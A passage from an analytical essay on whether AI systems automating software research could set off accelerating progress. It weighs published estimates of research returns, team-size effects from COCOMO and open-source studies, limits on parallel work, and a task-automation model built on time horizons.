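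Experiments also need computing, so research effort arguably grew faster than staff. To combine the two inputs, we need to know how much a 1% increase in each adds to research. In a competitive market, each input's effect should match its share of spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research computing and $700 million for salaries, which puts computing's share at 59%. Counting only research staff and including their equity raises that share to about 75%. At a middle value of 67%, research effort grew by 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15 log points a year, and r falls to 0.86.

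The next table repeats the calculation for two of the newer rates of software progress.

| Research effort counted as | Growth of effort, log points per year | r if software grows at 0.99 (text prediction) | r at 1.27 (time horizon) | r at 1.77 (38 benchmarks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staff | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.49 | 2.08 |
| OpenAI's staff and computing | 1.15 | 0.86 | 1.10 | 1.54 |

Moving from the first row to the second lowers r by about a quarter. At the oldest rate of progress, that takes r below the threshold of 1 (with θ = 1). The choice of numerator changes r even more. None of these combinations is quite consistent, because the 0.99 figure covers 2012 to 2023 and the OpenAI figures start when that period ends. Ho and Whitfill used a rate of 1.1, which gives an r of 0.96 with both inputs.

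The two rows also measure different returns. The 1.16 is the return to people if all past progress is attributed to them. The 0.86 is the return to people and computing growing together, but computing does not grow in a software intelligence explosion.

### The published estimates

Eth and Davidson use both data and judgement to put r at roughly 1 to 4 for AI software as a whole. They start from Erdil and colleagues' results and add a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm for large problems improved by 28% a year over several decades, while the number of people trained or employed in computing grew by about 7% a year, which gives a ratio of 4. They then allow up to a doubling for post-training and up to another doubling for capability gains that efficiency measures miss. These figures assume growing hardware, so they halve the range to 0.5 to 2 for fixed hardware.

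*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, arrives at an estimate of 1.2 through an explicit chain of adjustments. Davidson worked on this estimate too.

| Step | Adjustment | Running value |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research on image recognition | – | 1.4 |
| Better training yields more capable systems | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | × 1.45 | 4 |
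| Computing for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers get no new scales of hardware to explore | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen by 2030 as software nears its limits | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The range around the final value, 0.4 to 3.6, is simply three times lower and three times higher.

Both sources define a doubling of software as any improvement worth as much to research as doubling the number of AI systems. On that scale θ is 1 by definition, so their numbers correspond to θ·r for a measure such as training efficiency. In its second step, Forethought doubles its estimate to account for capability, which is an assumption about θ. Without that doubling, and with everything else unchanged, its final estimate would be about 0.6.

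*GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, has separate settings for the returns to software research, how quickly ideas run out, and the maximum software efficiency. Its default return of about 1.25 is a starting value that users can change, not a new measurement.

| Source | What improved | Measure of research effort | r | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | chess program, efficiency at fixed strength | tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
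| Erdil and colleagues | image recognition, training efficiency, 2012–2022 | authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 (90%) |
| Erdil and colleagues | reinforcement learning, practice needed, 2015–2019 | authors of papers | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 (90%) |
| Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | authors of papers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 (90%) |
| Erdil and colleagues | linear programming, 1998–2018 | authors of papers | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 (90%) |
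| Ho and Whitfill | language models | papers | 1.89 | – |
| Ho and Whitfill | image recognition | papers | 1.26 | – |
| Ho and Whitfill | reinforcement learning | papers | 1.2–1.9 | – |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software, growing hardware | several, with judgement | – | 1–4 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software, fixed hardware | several, with judgement | – | 0.5–2 |
| Forethought | AI software, fixed hardware | adjusted from image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
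| *GATE* | default setting for AI software | – | about 1.25 | – |

Tadepalli also uses the ratio method and gets 1.07 for θ·r, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

Most central values in the table lie a little above 1, but they are not independent, because the studies share much of their evidence. Forethought's estimate starts from Erdil and colleagues' result for image recognition, which Eth and Davidson also rely on. Ho and Whitfill use the same method and publication database as Erdil and colleagues but get 1.26 for image recognition instead of 1.44, so the details of the data alone can change r by almost 0.2.

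Chess has by far the best data, so Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the study by Erdil and colleagues, gives it the most weight. It is also the only field with a central estimate below 1. The chess measure of A suits this purpose better too, because it tracks how much computing a program needs when it runs. The image recognition estimate concerns training, and the reinforcement learning estimate concerns how much practice a system needs. But improving a chess program is a narrow task, and it's hard to know how much it has in common with improving language models.

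### Returns in other industries

Bloom and colleagues estimate r = 0.32 for the US economy, assuming λ = 1. At that value, each doubling of productivity takes almost nine times as much research as the last. Erdil and colleagues found r = 1.4 for image recognition, which means each doubling takes about 1.6 times as much research as the last. Eth and Davidson cite Davidson's earlier estimates of r for computer hardware, which are about 7 over its history and about 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022, though they think both may be somewhat too high.

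Software's returns therefore fall within a very wide range. Forethought uses the lower returns in most other fields as a reason to expect software's returns to decline, which is part of its case for the last step in its chain. The comparison is suggestive at best, because each field measures A on its own scale. Doubling economic productivity is a far larger achievement than doubling training efficiency, which has happened more than once a year.

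The threshold for r also differs, because in a growing economy higher productivity leads to more investment, which feeds back into output and research. Erdil and colleagues show that growth then accelerates if r plus the exponent on capital exceeds 1. If that exponent is about a third, the threshold for r is about two thirds. The economy-wide estimate of r is still well below that.

### Hardware grew at the same time

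Every historical estimate of AI software progress comes from a period of rapidly growing computing power. If some of that progress came from the extra computing power, estimates that credit it all to researchers overstate what researchers could achieve on fixed hardware. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have improved at similarly rapid rates, which may mean that each depends on the other. It concludes that the data do not provide strong evidence for a software-only explosion.

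The OpenAI figures give a rough idea of the size of the bias. Suppose a 1% increase in computing raises research effort by 0.67%, and a 1% increase in labour raises it by 0.33%. If only labour grows, research effort grows a third as fast as labour, so the return to labour alone is a third of 0.86, or about 0.29. The same correction reduces Ho and Whitfill's figure for language models from 1.89 to 0.63.

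Eth and Davidson have several replies. Better algorithms reduce the computing each experiment needs, so fixed hardware can run more experiments. Researchers can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing. A large AI workforce could design experiments more carefully and stop unpromising ones early. And some kinds of progress, such as better prompting, need little computing.

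The first reply is the easiest to quantify. Suppose each doubling of A halves the computing each experiment needs. Experiments and AI labour would then both grow in step with A, and the reduction to a third would no longer apply. But experiments must then have needed less and less computing in the past too. Effective computing for experiments therefore grew by 1.3 + 0.99 = 2.29 log points a year, and total research effort by about 1.8. Dividing 0.99 by 1.8 gives an r of 0.55, which is nearly twice 0.29 but still well below 1. Even with software growth of 1.77, r is only about 0.76.

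These calculations assume that the shares stay at two thirds and one third when AI labour becomes abundant. In their other replies, Eth and Davidson in effect argue that labour's share would rise, because researchers with plenty of labour and little computing would change how they work. That is plausible, but their halving of r is a guess about the size of the shift.

Forethought's discount for fixed experimental computing is smaller still, at 25%. This seems inconsistent with its own model, which attributes half of software progress to labour and half to computing. If computing had grown only as fast as labour, that split would imply a 50% discount. With the other adjustments unchanged, the final estimate would then be about 0.8 instead of 1.2. Forethought justifies the smaller discount by arguing that the most useful experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs. Since those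 runs grew along with the supply of chips, researchers could never run more of them. If that is right, past progress owed less to growing computing than the model suggests.

Growing hardware may also have helped by opening up new scales at which nobody had yet looked for good algorithms. Forethought's factor of 9/16 is meant to correct for this. It is the ratio of the nine-month doubling time for image recognition to the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found at a fixed level of accuracy. The direction of the correction is reasonable, but its size is close to arbitrary, because Hernandez and Brown's rate could change by a factor of about ten with a different accuracy threshold. The retraining experiments by Gundlach and colleagues are also consistent with almost any correction, depending on how often researchers on fixed hardware would come up with something like the Transformer.

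The chess estimate is less exposed to this bias than it might appear, because its measure of effort counts experiments directly. Its 0.83 is therefore the return to running more tests, including the work of preparing them. We can't use it to predict what would happen if the number of developers rose and the number of tests did not.

### Miscounted researchers

Errors in counting researchers could push r in either direction. Counting only OpenAI's staff leaves out researchers at universities and competitors, whose ideas the company also uses. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the leading companies, so a broader count would lower g_E and raise r. If relevant effort grew by 0.6 log points a year instead of 0.85, software growth of 0.99 would imply an r of 1.65.

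Paper counts have a similar problem when research in one field contributes to another. Language models use residual connections, which pass information around a layer of a neural network and owe a lot to work on image recognition. A count of language papers misses that work, but a count of all AI papers would include much research that had nothing to do with language models. Bloom and colleagues left lighting out of their study for the same reason. They had a good record of its falling price but could not count the research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs that contributed to the fall.

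When hiring is fast, headcount can also grow faster than effective labour, because new researchers may be less productive than existing ones. The true r is then higher than the ratio.

The use of AI in research has the opposite effect. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Headcount omits that work, so its growth understates the growth in effective research labour. Ratios based on pre-2025 data should be largely unaffected, but in newer data, dividing by headcount growth will overstate r by an increasing amount.

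It isn't clear which of these errors is larger. Erdil and colleagues say that the measure of effort should ideally be the one that best predicts progress, but they report that this approach often fails because in many fields no available measure predicts progress better than assuming that effort has no effect.

### Missing post-training gains

Leaving out post-training lowers the measured growth of software, which biases r downwards. Forethought raises its estimate by 45% to compensate, and Eth and Davidson allow for an increase of up to 100%. The newer rates of progress are a rough check on these adjustments because they come from tests of finished models. The time-horizon rate of 1.27 is 28% higher than the text-prediction rate of 0.99, and the benchmark rate of 1.77 is 79% higher. Both adjustments are therefore plausible, although the newer rates also cover later years, when progress may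 have been faster for other reasons.

The adjustment for post-training applies only to the older rates, because applying it to 1.27 or 1.77 would count much of the same progress twice.

### A parallel-labour exponent above 1

In all four fields where Erdil and colleagues had a single observation, the median estimate of λ is above 1, ranging from 1.26 for linear programming to 2.14 for SAT solvers. These medians conflict with the usual assumption that researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work, which implies a λ below 1.

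These values are weak evidence of how researchers actually work together. Under the prior, λ was equally likely to be above or below 1, and one growth rate can't separate λ from β. When the observed ratio is above 1, the update both raises the estimate of λ and lowers that of β. For image recognition, the 90% interval for λ runs from 0.29 to 6.02, so the data rule out few plausible values of λ.

Ho and Whitfill also estimate a λ above 1. They accept that this is unrealistic, but hope that r, the ratio of λ to β, is still about right even though λ and β are not. This is a reasonable defence of r, because under steady growth the ratio is the same for any λ, so capping λ at 1 mostly lowers β. The cap may also lower r slightly in young fields. With a lower λ, these fields take longer to reach steady growth, and a ratio that includes their fast early progress will be too high. The defence does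 not apply to forecasts of how quickly progress would accelerate.

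## How much does adding more workers in parallel help?

Growth rates alone can't determine λ, and the estimates above 1 are weak evidence. The only remaining estimate is 0.39, for the chess program Stockfish. Other evidence has to come from what happens when more people work on the same problem at once, and most of it is about software engineering.

### Duplication, coordination and waiting

Doubling every input to research may not double its output. A company that doubles every input to its factories can at least double its output by doing the same thing twice, but *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) points out that a second copy of a discovery is worth almost nothing. More researchers help only if they can split the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

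Suppose a field has 100 promising ideas, and each researcher independently picks one at random. Ten researchers will test 9.6 different ideas on average, 100 will test 63, and 1,000 will test practically all of them. Going from 10 to 100 researchers corresponds to a λ of 0.82, but going from 100 to 1,000 corresponds to only 0.20. The growth equation uses a single λ for teams of every size, which would be badly wrong in this example.

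Researchers can avoid duplicating work by talking to each other, but talking takes time. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system in the 1960s, concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later, which is now called Brooks's law. Newcomers need training from people already busy with the project, and each one adds communication paths. A team of n people contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for 10 people and 4,950 for 100. If each person spends 1% of their time communicating with each colleague, total useful work peaks at about 50 people, who spend half their time communicating. A team of 100 would spend 99% of its time communicating and get only as much done as one person working alone.

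Counting a path between every pair of people gives a worst case, because few organisations need every pair to talk. A strict hierarchy connects n people with only n−1 links. Brooks's law also describes a short-run effect, since newcomers eventually finish their training. So the count of paths shows that λ depends on how well a team can divide its work, but it doesn't give a value for λ.

Some steps also have to wait for earlier ones. Trammell gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it within ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. AI training runs have the same problem, because each computation builds on the last. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but each experiment takes as long as before.

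### What a cost-estimation formula implies

In 1981, Barry Boehm published COCOMO, one of the best-known formulas for predicting how many people a software project will take. He and his colleagues later revised it as COCOMO II. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024), a re-examination of research on team size, lists COCOMO II among the classic works on software productivity.

In its simplest form, COCOMO has two equations. Effort W, in person-months, rises with program size S, and the duration T, in months, rises with effort:

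W = a · S^m and T = b · W^s

The constants a and b do not affect λ. The average number of staff is N = W/T, which is proportional to W^(1−s). Output per month is S/T, which is proportional to W^(1/m − s). Combining the two gives

output per month ∝ N^((1/m − s)/(1 − s))

so the exponent on N is the implied λ. With round values of 1.1 for m and one third for s, it is 0.86. The published exponents give a range around that:

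| Version of the formula | m | s | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981, small teams on familiar work | 1.05 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| 1981, intermediate projects | 1.12 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| 1981, projects under tight technical constraints | 1.20 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| COCOMO II, nominal settings | 1.10 | 0.32 | 0.87 |

These values compare small projects with large ones, each with its usual number of staff. But λ is meant to describe the effect of adding people to the same problem, and COCOMO II's correction for rushed schedules seems more relevant to that. Under this correction, finishing a project in 75% of the normal time takes 43% more total effort. The team must then be 1.43/0.75 = 1.91 times as large on average, and it works 1.33 times as fast, which implies a λ of about 0.45. Research probably lies between these cases, since extra researchers can join existing projects or start new ones.

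Even so, a planning formula is weak evidence about research. Engineers usually know what they are building and can divide it up in advance, whereas researchers don't know which ideas will work. The exponent m also combines the inefficiency of larger teams with the difficulty of larger programs, which have more interacting parts and might take more effort per line even for a single programmer. In the growth equation, that kind of difficulty is part of β, not λ. And s partly reflects how managers staff their projects. Boehm fitted the original formula to 63 past projects, and the revised version used 161, none with a workforce anywhere near the millions.

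### Open-source teams

Open-source projects provide much more data, because their public records show who changed what and when. Two research teams used these records to measure how output depends on team size and reached opposite conclusions.

Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, studied 164 projects with between 5 and 1,678 contributors. For each five-day window in a project's history, they compared the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, with the number of active developers. On average, commits rose as the number of developers to the power of about 4/3, so twice as many developers made about 2.5 times as many commits. For the Apache web server, the exponent was 1.5. Taken as estimates of λ, both exponents would be well above 1.

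Sornette and colleagues offer two explanations. A commit can trigger others, such as when a developer fixes a bug in someone else's change. Contributions are also extremely unequal, and a larger group is more likely to include one of the few people who contribute an enormous amount. Neither explanation is very encouraging for AI research. Fixing a colleague's bug adds commits but doesn't necessarily speed up progress, and identical copies of one AI system should differ much less in productivity than human volunteers do. Sornette and colleagues' formula also gives an exponent of only about 1.09 for the inequality among Apache's developers, well below the measured 1.5.

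The method of counting developers may explain much of the result. A developer counts as active in a window only if they commit something in it, so a busy week raises both the number of commits and the number of active developers. Suppose a project has 100 developers who work independently, and each commit comes from one of them at random. In a quiet week with 10 commits, about 9.5 developers count as active on average. In a busy week with 100 commits, about 63 do. Commits have increased 10-fold but active developers only 6.6-fold, which gives an exponent of 1.2 without any teamwork.

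Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer, in *From Aristotle to Ringelmann* (2016), found that output per developer falls as teams grow. They call this a strong Ringelmann effect, after a 1913 finding that people pull less hard on a rope in larger groups. Their data cover 58 of the 100 most copied projects on GitHub, with more than 580,000 commits by over 30,000 contributors. They measured output by how much code changed, not the number of commits. Falling output per developer implies λ is below 1, although total output may still rise.

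Records of who edited whose code link the decline to coordination. The decline was stronger in projects where these connections became denser as the team grew. *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019) explains that developers in such projects have to coordinate their changes with more colleagues. This is the mechanism behind Brooks's law, and it gives some reason to believe that the decline is not just a measurement artifact.

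But the size of the decline is doubtful, because Scholtes and colleagues also counted people as team members for months after their last contribution. A popular project therefore accumulates many members who do very little. Suppose 10 regular developers each produce 10 units of work a week, and 90 occasional contributors then join who produce 0.1 units each. Output rises from 100 to 109 while the team grows tenfold, which implies a λ of 0.04 even though nobody has slowed down.

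The choice of projects probably matters too. Maillart and Sornette's reply, *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016), notes that Scholtes and colleagues' projects had more than 500 contributors on average, while most of those in the earlier study were far smaller. Sornette and colleagues themselves found that the advantage of extra developers shrinks in large groups. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* also cites a study of GitHub projects with fewer than 20 contributors, which found that output grew more than proportionally with the number of contributors.

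The difference between commits and lines of code is a less likely explanation. In most of Sornette and colleagues' projects, lines of code rose at least in proportion to commits, so switching measures should not turn an exponent above 1 into one below 1. But both measures are poor guides to progress. *Big Data = Big Insights?* (2022), a study of Brooks's law on GitHub, cites evidence that rankings of developers by commits agree only weakly with rankings by their team leaders. It also cites a report that commercial software teams are most productive with nine members, which would fit a pattern where extra people help small teams but hinder large ones.

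Putting either study's exponent into a growth model would be a mistake. But the studies do make a λ above 1 hard to defend for large teams, because the main evidence for it comes from small groups and from a measure that would tend to show a λ above 1 whether or not that were true.

### A ceiling on parallel work

Any constant λ above zero implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's chips could support the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, so AI companies may far exceed the team sizes for which there is evidence. If a company went from 2,000 researchers to 2 million and had enough computing for their experiments, the growth equation would predict progress 380 times as fast at λ = 0.86, 63 times as fast at 0.6 and 22 times as fast at 0.45. Chan and colleagues warn that the equation may not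 hold for so much labour.

Trammell argues that at any moment a field can use only a limited amount of research labour productively. The limit depends on what he calls parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods for dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results. Examples include accurate simulators that let engineers test many designs at once and Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents. Effective research input is then the smaller of two quantities, the labour available and the labour that parallelization technology allows the field to use.

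His argument can be expressed in the growth equation by adding one exponent. Suppose a 1% rise in the software level A raises the ceiling by q percent. Labour rises by θ percent, so once the ceiling binds, the smaller of θ and q takes the place of θ:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ·min(θ, q) − β)

Trammell distinguishes three cases, which the table illustrates with λ = 1, β = 0.72 and θ = 1, so that r is 1.39:

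| How fast the ceiling rises | q | Change in growth rate per doubling of A | Doublings until growth is tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least as fast as research labour | 1 or more | +21% | 12 |
| More slowly than labour, but fast enough for acceleration | 0.85 | +9% | 26 |
| Just fast enough for steady growth | 0.72 | 0 | never |

If q were even lower, growth would fade. An r above 1 is therefore still necessary for acceleration when θ is 1, but no longer sufficient. Trammell believes that research has usually been short of researchers, not of ways to use them. If he is right, the ceiling did not affect historical growth rates, so we can't use them to estimate it.

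The limit on how many workers can usefully work in parallel could be much higher for AI than for people. New copies can start with everything that existing copies know, which avoids the training delay described in Brooks's law, and they can share code and experimental records directly. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. But copies of one system tend to make the same mistakes and favour the same ideas. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. A manager could give every copy a different idea to test, but this helps less if all the copies overlook the same promising ideas.

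Some ceiling almost certainly exists at any given moment, but it is much less clear how high it is or how fast it would rise if millions of AI workers tried to raise it. Trammell says researchers have barely studied this parameter, and he offers no estimate of it.

### Faster workers instead of more workers

Better software and chips could also make each AI worker think faster. A worker that thinks twice as fast does twice as much without duplicating others' work or adding communication paths. It also finishes a chain of reasoning in half the time, which adding a second worker can't do if every step depends on the one before.

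Davidson and Houlden build this difference into their model for Forethought. They set λ to 0.6 and apply it to the number of workers but not to their speed. They attribute only half of software progress to labour, so they halve the exponent in both cases. Replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems then makes progress 30^(0.6 × 0.5), or about 2.8, times as fast. Making each system think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 30^0.5, or about 5.5, for a total speedup of about 15 times.

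With these assumptions, doubling every worker's speed is worth as much as having 3.2 times as many workers. A company choosing between many slow copies and fewer fast ones should therefore prefer the fast ones, as long as doubling the speed reduces the number of copies by less than about two thirds. This appears as a higher θ in the growth equation.

Faster thinking does not shorten the wait for experiments, however. If a researcher spends half of a project waiting for training runs, thinking 30 times as fast makes the whole project only 1.9 times as fast. Speed should therefore help most with work such as writing code, analysing results and developing theory, and least with research that depends on long training runs.

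The value of 0.6 is a guess, and Davidson and Houlden say they know of no good evidence for it. It lies between the two values implied by COCOMO II, but that does not really confirm it. They halve it to account for labour's share of progress, which gives a central exponent of 0.3 for parallel labour, with a range of 0.15 to 0.6. Their model holds computing for experiments constant, so this 0.3 replaces λ in the growth equation.

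Such a low exponent makes the feedback loop slow. With Davidson and Houlden's central r of 1.2, the implied β is 0.25, and each doubling of software raises the growth rate by only about 3.5%, compared with 31% in Chan and colleagues' calculation. If r stayed at 1.2, the growth rate would take about 66 doublings to rise tenfold, more than the 24 to 64 possible in the model before software reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden estimate an initial eightfold jump when AI systems take over the research. With central values, most of the speed-up in their model therefore comes from this jump rather than from later acceleration.

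## How much more research can better AI software do?

An AI company can get more research out of the same chips by making its AI systems think faster, running more copies of them, giving them tasks that only people could do before, or building systems with better judgement. The capability return θ has to cover all of these in one number. If better software only reduced the computing power each AI worker needed, the natural value of θ would be 1, since the number of copies would rise in proportion to the software level A.

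Much software progress gives AI systems new abilities rather than just making them cheaper to run. Eth and Davidson compare two successors to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly did the same work at lower cost, while GPT-4 could do more. They observe that developers are generally much more excited by upgrades like GPT-4, and that new abilities account for most of AI's growing economic importance. This is a good reason to doubt that lower cost captures all the gains from better software, but it doesn't give a value for θ. To find one, we would need to know how many copies of GPT-3.5 could do the work of one GPT-4.

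θ may not have a single fixed value. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If research labour is a single quantity, then some number of first-year computer science students must be able to do better AI research than Radford. Enough students might be better than him at cleaning data, but it is hard to believe they would be better at choosing what to work on. θ then depends on which tasks are holding research back, and it can change as AI systems take over more of them.

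### Research as many tasks

Tadepalli therefore replaces the single pool of labour with a large number of research tasks. AI systems can do a share *a* of the work, and only people can do the rest. The tasks complement each other, so extra work on one is a poor substitute for missing work on another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily work on one task can replace work on another, and it must be below 1 in this model.

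Let X be the AI labour that the company's chips can supply, in equivalent researchers, and L the number of human researchers. People concentrate on the tasks that AI systems can't do, and AI labour spreads evenly over the others. Effective research labour is then

E = [a^(1/σ) · X^(−(1−σ)/σ) + (1−a)^(1/σ) · L^(−(1−σ)/σ)]^(−σ/(1−σ))

If σ is 0.5, this simplifies to E = 1/(a²/X + (1−a)²/L). The next table applies this formula to a company with 1,000 human researchers.

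| Share of work AI can do | E with AI labour of 1 million | E with AI labour of 10 million | E with unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 90% | 92,500 | 99,200 | 100,000 |
| 99% | 926,000 | 5.05 million | 10 million |

When AI systems can do only half the work, a tenfold increase in AI labour adds almost nothing to research labour, because the people doing the other half limit the pace. When AI systems can do 99% of the work, the same increase raises research labour more than fivefold.

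Automating more tasks without adding AI labour fails for a different reason. Past a certain point, each newly automated task only spreads the same AI labour more thinly. With AI labour of 1 million, E can never exceed 1,001,000, the total number of human and AI workers.

The last column gives L/(1−a)^(1/(1−σ)), the most research a company can do while people remain responsible for a share 1−a of the work. Halving this human-only share quadruples the maximum if σ is 0.5, but only doubles it if σ is 0, meaning that no task can make up for another.

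### Two conditions for acceleration

Suppose A measures inference efficiency, so that AI labour X rises by 1% when A does. Suppose also that the human-only share shrinks by μ percent each time A rises by 1%. The ceiling then rises by μ/(1−σ) percent. In the long run, the slower of the two determines how fast research labour grows:

long-run θ = min(1, μ/(1−σ))

Growth keeps accelerating only if θ·r exceeds 1, which now requires both the efficiency return, r, and r·μ/(1−σ) to exceed 1. Tadepalli calls the second quantity the capability return, but that name already refers to θ, so "automation return" is clearer. The automation return is the number of times the ceiling doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

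The minimum has the same form as Trammell's limit on parallel work, but here the limit comes from tasks that AI systems can't do at all. Fast progress on one side can't compensate for slow progress on the other.

### From time horizons to automated work

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks with a record of which ones AI systems can do. Tadepalli's main empirical contribution is a way to estimate how fast the automated share grows without one. It rests on four assumptions:

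1. The difficulty of a task depends only on how long a skilled person needs for it.
2. An AI system can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer.
3. Each task counts in proportion to the hours of work it contains.
4. Above some length, the share of hours in tasks longer than T falls in proportion to T^(−k), a pattern called a Pareto tail.

Under these assumptions, each doubling of the time horizon multiplies the remaining human work by 2^(−k). His central value for k is 1.31, which gives a factor of 0.40, so each doubling automates about 60% of what remains. If a system with a 4-hour horizon left people with half of the work, one with an 8-hour horizon would leave them with 20%, and one with a 16-hour horizon would leave them with 8%.

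The full calculation uses six inputs. Growth rates are in log points per year.

| Input | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of inference efficiency | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 |
| Growth of research labour | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 |
| Growth of the time horizon | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 |
| Software's share of horizon growth | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 |
| Tail index k | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 |
| Elasticity of substitution σ | 0.61 | 0–0.83 |

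The efficiency return is 0.92/0.86 = 1.07, so doubling cumulative research makes AI systems about 2.1 times as efficient to run. If the return fell by only 6%, it would reach the threshold.

The automation return can be derived from how fast software alone lengthens the horizon, which is 1.93 × 0.46 = 0.89 log points a year. Multiplying by k gives the rate at which the human-only share shrinks, 1.16 log points a year, so the share halves about every seven months. Dividing that rate by 1 − σ (0.39) gives growth in the ceiling of about 3.0 log points a year. Dividing that growth by the growth of research labour gives an automation return of roughly 3.5, or 3.45 with unrounded inputs. Each doubling of research therefore raises the ceiling about 11-fold.

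With these central values, both conditions hold, the efficiency condition by the smaller margin. To test how much errors in the inputs matter, Tadepalli drew all six inputs at random from their ranges 200,000 times. The 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52 for the efficiency return and from 0.60 to 8.22 for the automation return. Both conditions held in 49% of draws, only the automation condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%.

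The 49% is the share of draws from distributions that he chose to span the published evidence, and he warns that it is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion. Other reasonable choices would change it a lot. For example, his central efficiency rate of 0.92 gives half the weight to the price-based estimate of 1.17 and a sixth to each of three training-based estimates. With that rate, the efficiency condition holds in 56% of draws. If we keep his spread, it holds in roughly 76% with the price-based estimate alone and roughly 42% with a plain average of the four estimates.

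The finding that efficiency is the weaker side looks more robust, since it held in 80% of draws. It depends on the automation return being as high as he estimates, but not on the growth of research labour, which affects both returns equally.

### How solid is the automation return?

Tadepalli's central value of 3.45 is high even compared with the median across his own draws, which is 2.01. It is higher because his central values for k and σ both lie in the upper part of their ranges.

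The tail index k is the weakest input. It comes from tasks that METR uses to measure time horizons. Only 96 of the medium-length and long tasks have completion times from people who finished them under test conditions, and three quarters of those took less than 1.3 hours. The central estimate uses only the 15 tasks that took more than four hours. Even if these were a random sample of research work, the standard error would be at least a quarter of the estimate.

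METR's tasks are not a random sample of researchers' work, because METR chose them to test AI systems. Measured times for very long tasks are also missing. METR estimates that 31 tasks in its collection take eight hours or more, but only five of them have measured times, and the longest measured time is 18.5 hours.

This cut-off raises the estimate of k. The estimate is 1 divided by the average of ln(T/4) across the 15 tasks, where T is a task's length in hours and each task is weighted by T. Since no task exceeds 18.5 hours, the average can't be larger than ln(18.5/4), or 1.53. The estimate therefore couldn't have been below 0.65, even if much of AI research consisted of projects that take months.

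The estimate of k also depends on where the tail is taken to start, which it wouldn't do much if the lengths followed a Pareto tail. It is 0.52 for tasks longer than one hour, 0.73 above two hours and 1.31 above four. At 0.52, each doubling of the horizon automates only 30% of the remaining work, so a system with a 16-hour horizon would leave people with 24% of the work in the earlier example, instead of 8%.

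Weighting each task equally gives a further check on k. In a true Pareto tail, weighting tasks by their hours instead lowers the index by exactly 1, since long tasks contain more hours. The same 15 tasks give an index of 1.74 when weighted equally, which implies a k of 0.74 rather than 1.31. We would expect this gap if the longest tasks were missing.

Tadepalli compares his estimate with two other datasets. A study of experienced open-source developers gives a k of 1.87, but the developers were supposed to submit work that would take at most two hours, which again removes long tasks. GDPval, a collection of 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations, includes one that takes 605 hours. Its published figures give an index of 1.34, but this index counts tasks, and he notes that it isn't directly comparable with his estimate of 1.31. Subtracting 1 gives a k of 0.34, below the bottom of his range. GDPval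 covers work far removed from AI research, so 0.34 is no better as a central estimate, but it shows that the similarity between 1.31 and 1.34 does little to support his estimate.

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their central values.

| Change | Efficiency return | Automation return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.07 | 3.45 |
| k = 0.74, implied by counting the 15 tasks equally | 1.07 | 1.95 |
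| k = 0.52, from tasks longer than one hour | 1.07 | 1.37 |
| k = 0.34, implied by GDPval | 1.07 | 0.90 |
| σ = 0 | 1.07 | 1.35 |
| Horizon doubles every 196 days, as over 2019–2025 | 1.07 | 2.31 |
| Efficiency growth of 1.17, from prices alone | 1.36 | 3.45 |
| Research effort grows at 1.15, counting computing | 0.80 | 2.58 |

Most single changes leave the automation return above 1, but two moderately pessimistic changes together can bring it below 1. For example, the return is 0.54 with k at 0.52 and σ at 0. Tadepalli acknowledges that no one has estimated σ for AI research tasks. He takes 0.61 from the *GATE* model, and other models of AI and economic growth use 0.5 or 0.67. All of these values are based on the wider economy.

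The assumption that length alone determines difficulty may matter even more. METR scores its tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, and the average task has 3.2 of them. The tasks have a clear scope and automatic scoring, and they need little outside context. A researcher may take ten minutes to decide whether a surprising result is a bug or a discovery, but an AI system with a ten-minute horizon may not be able to do it well. If people keep doing the short but messy tasks, the human-only share will shrink more slowly than it would if difficulty depended only on length.

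### Can θ exceed 1 for a while?

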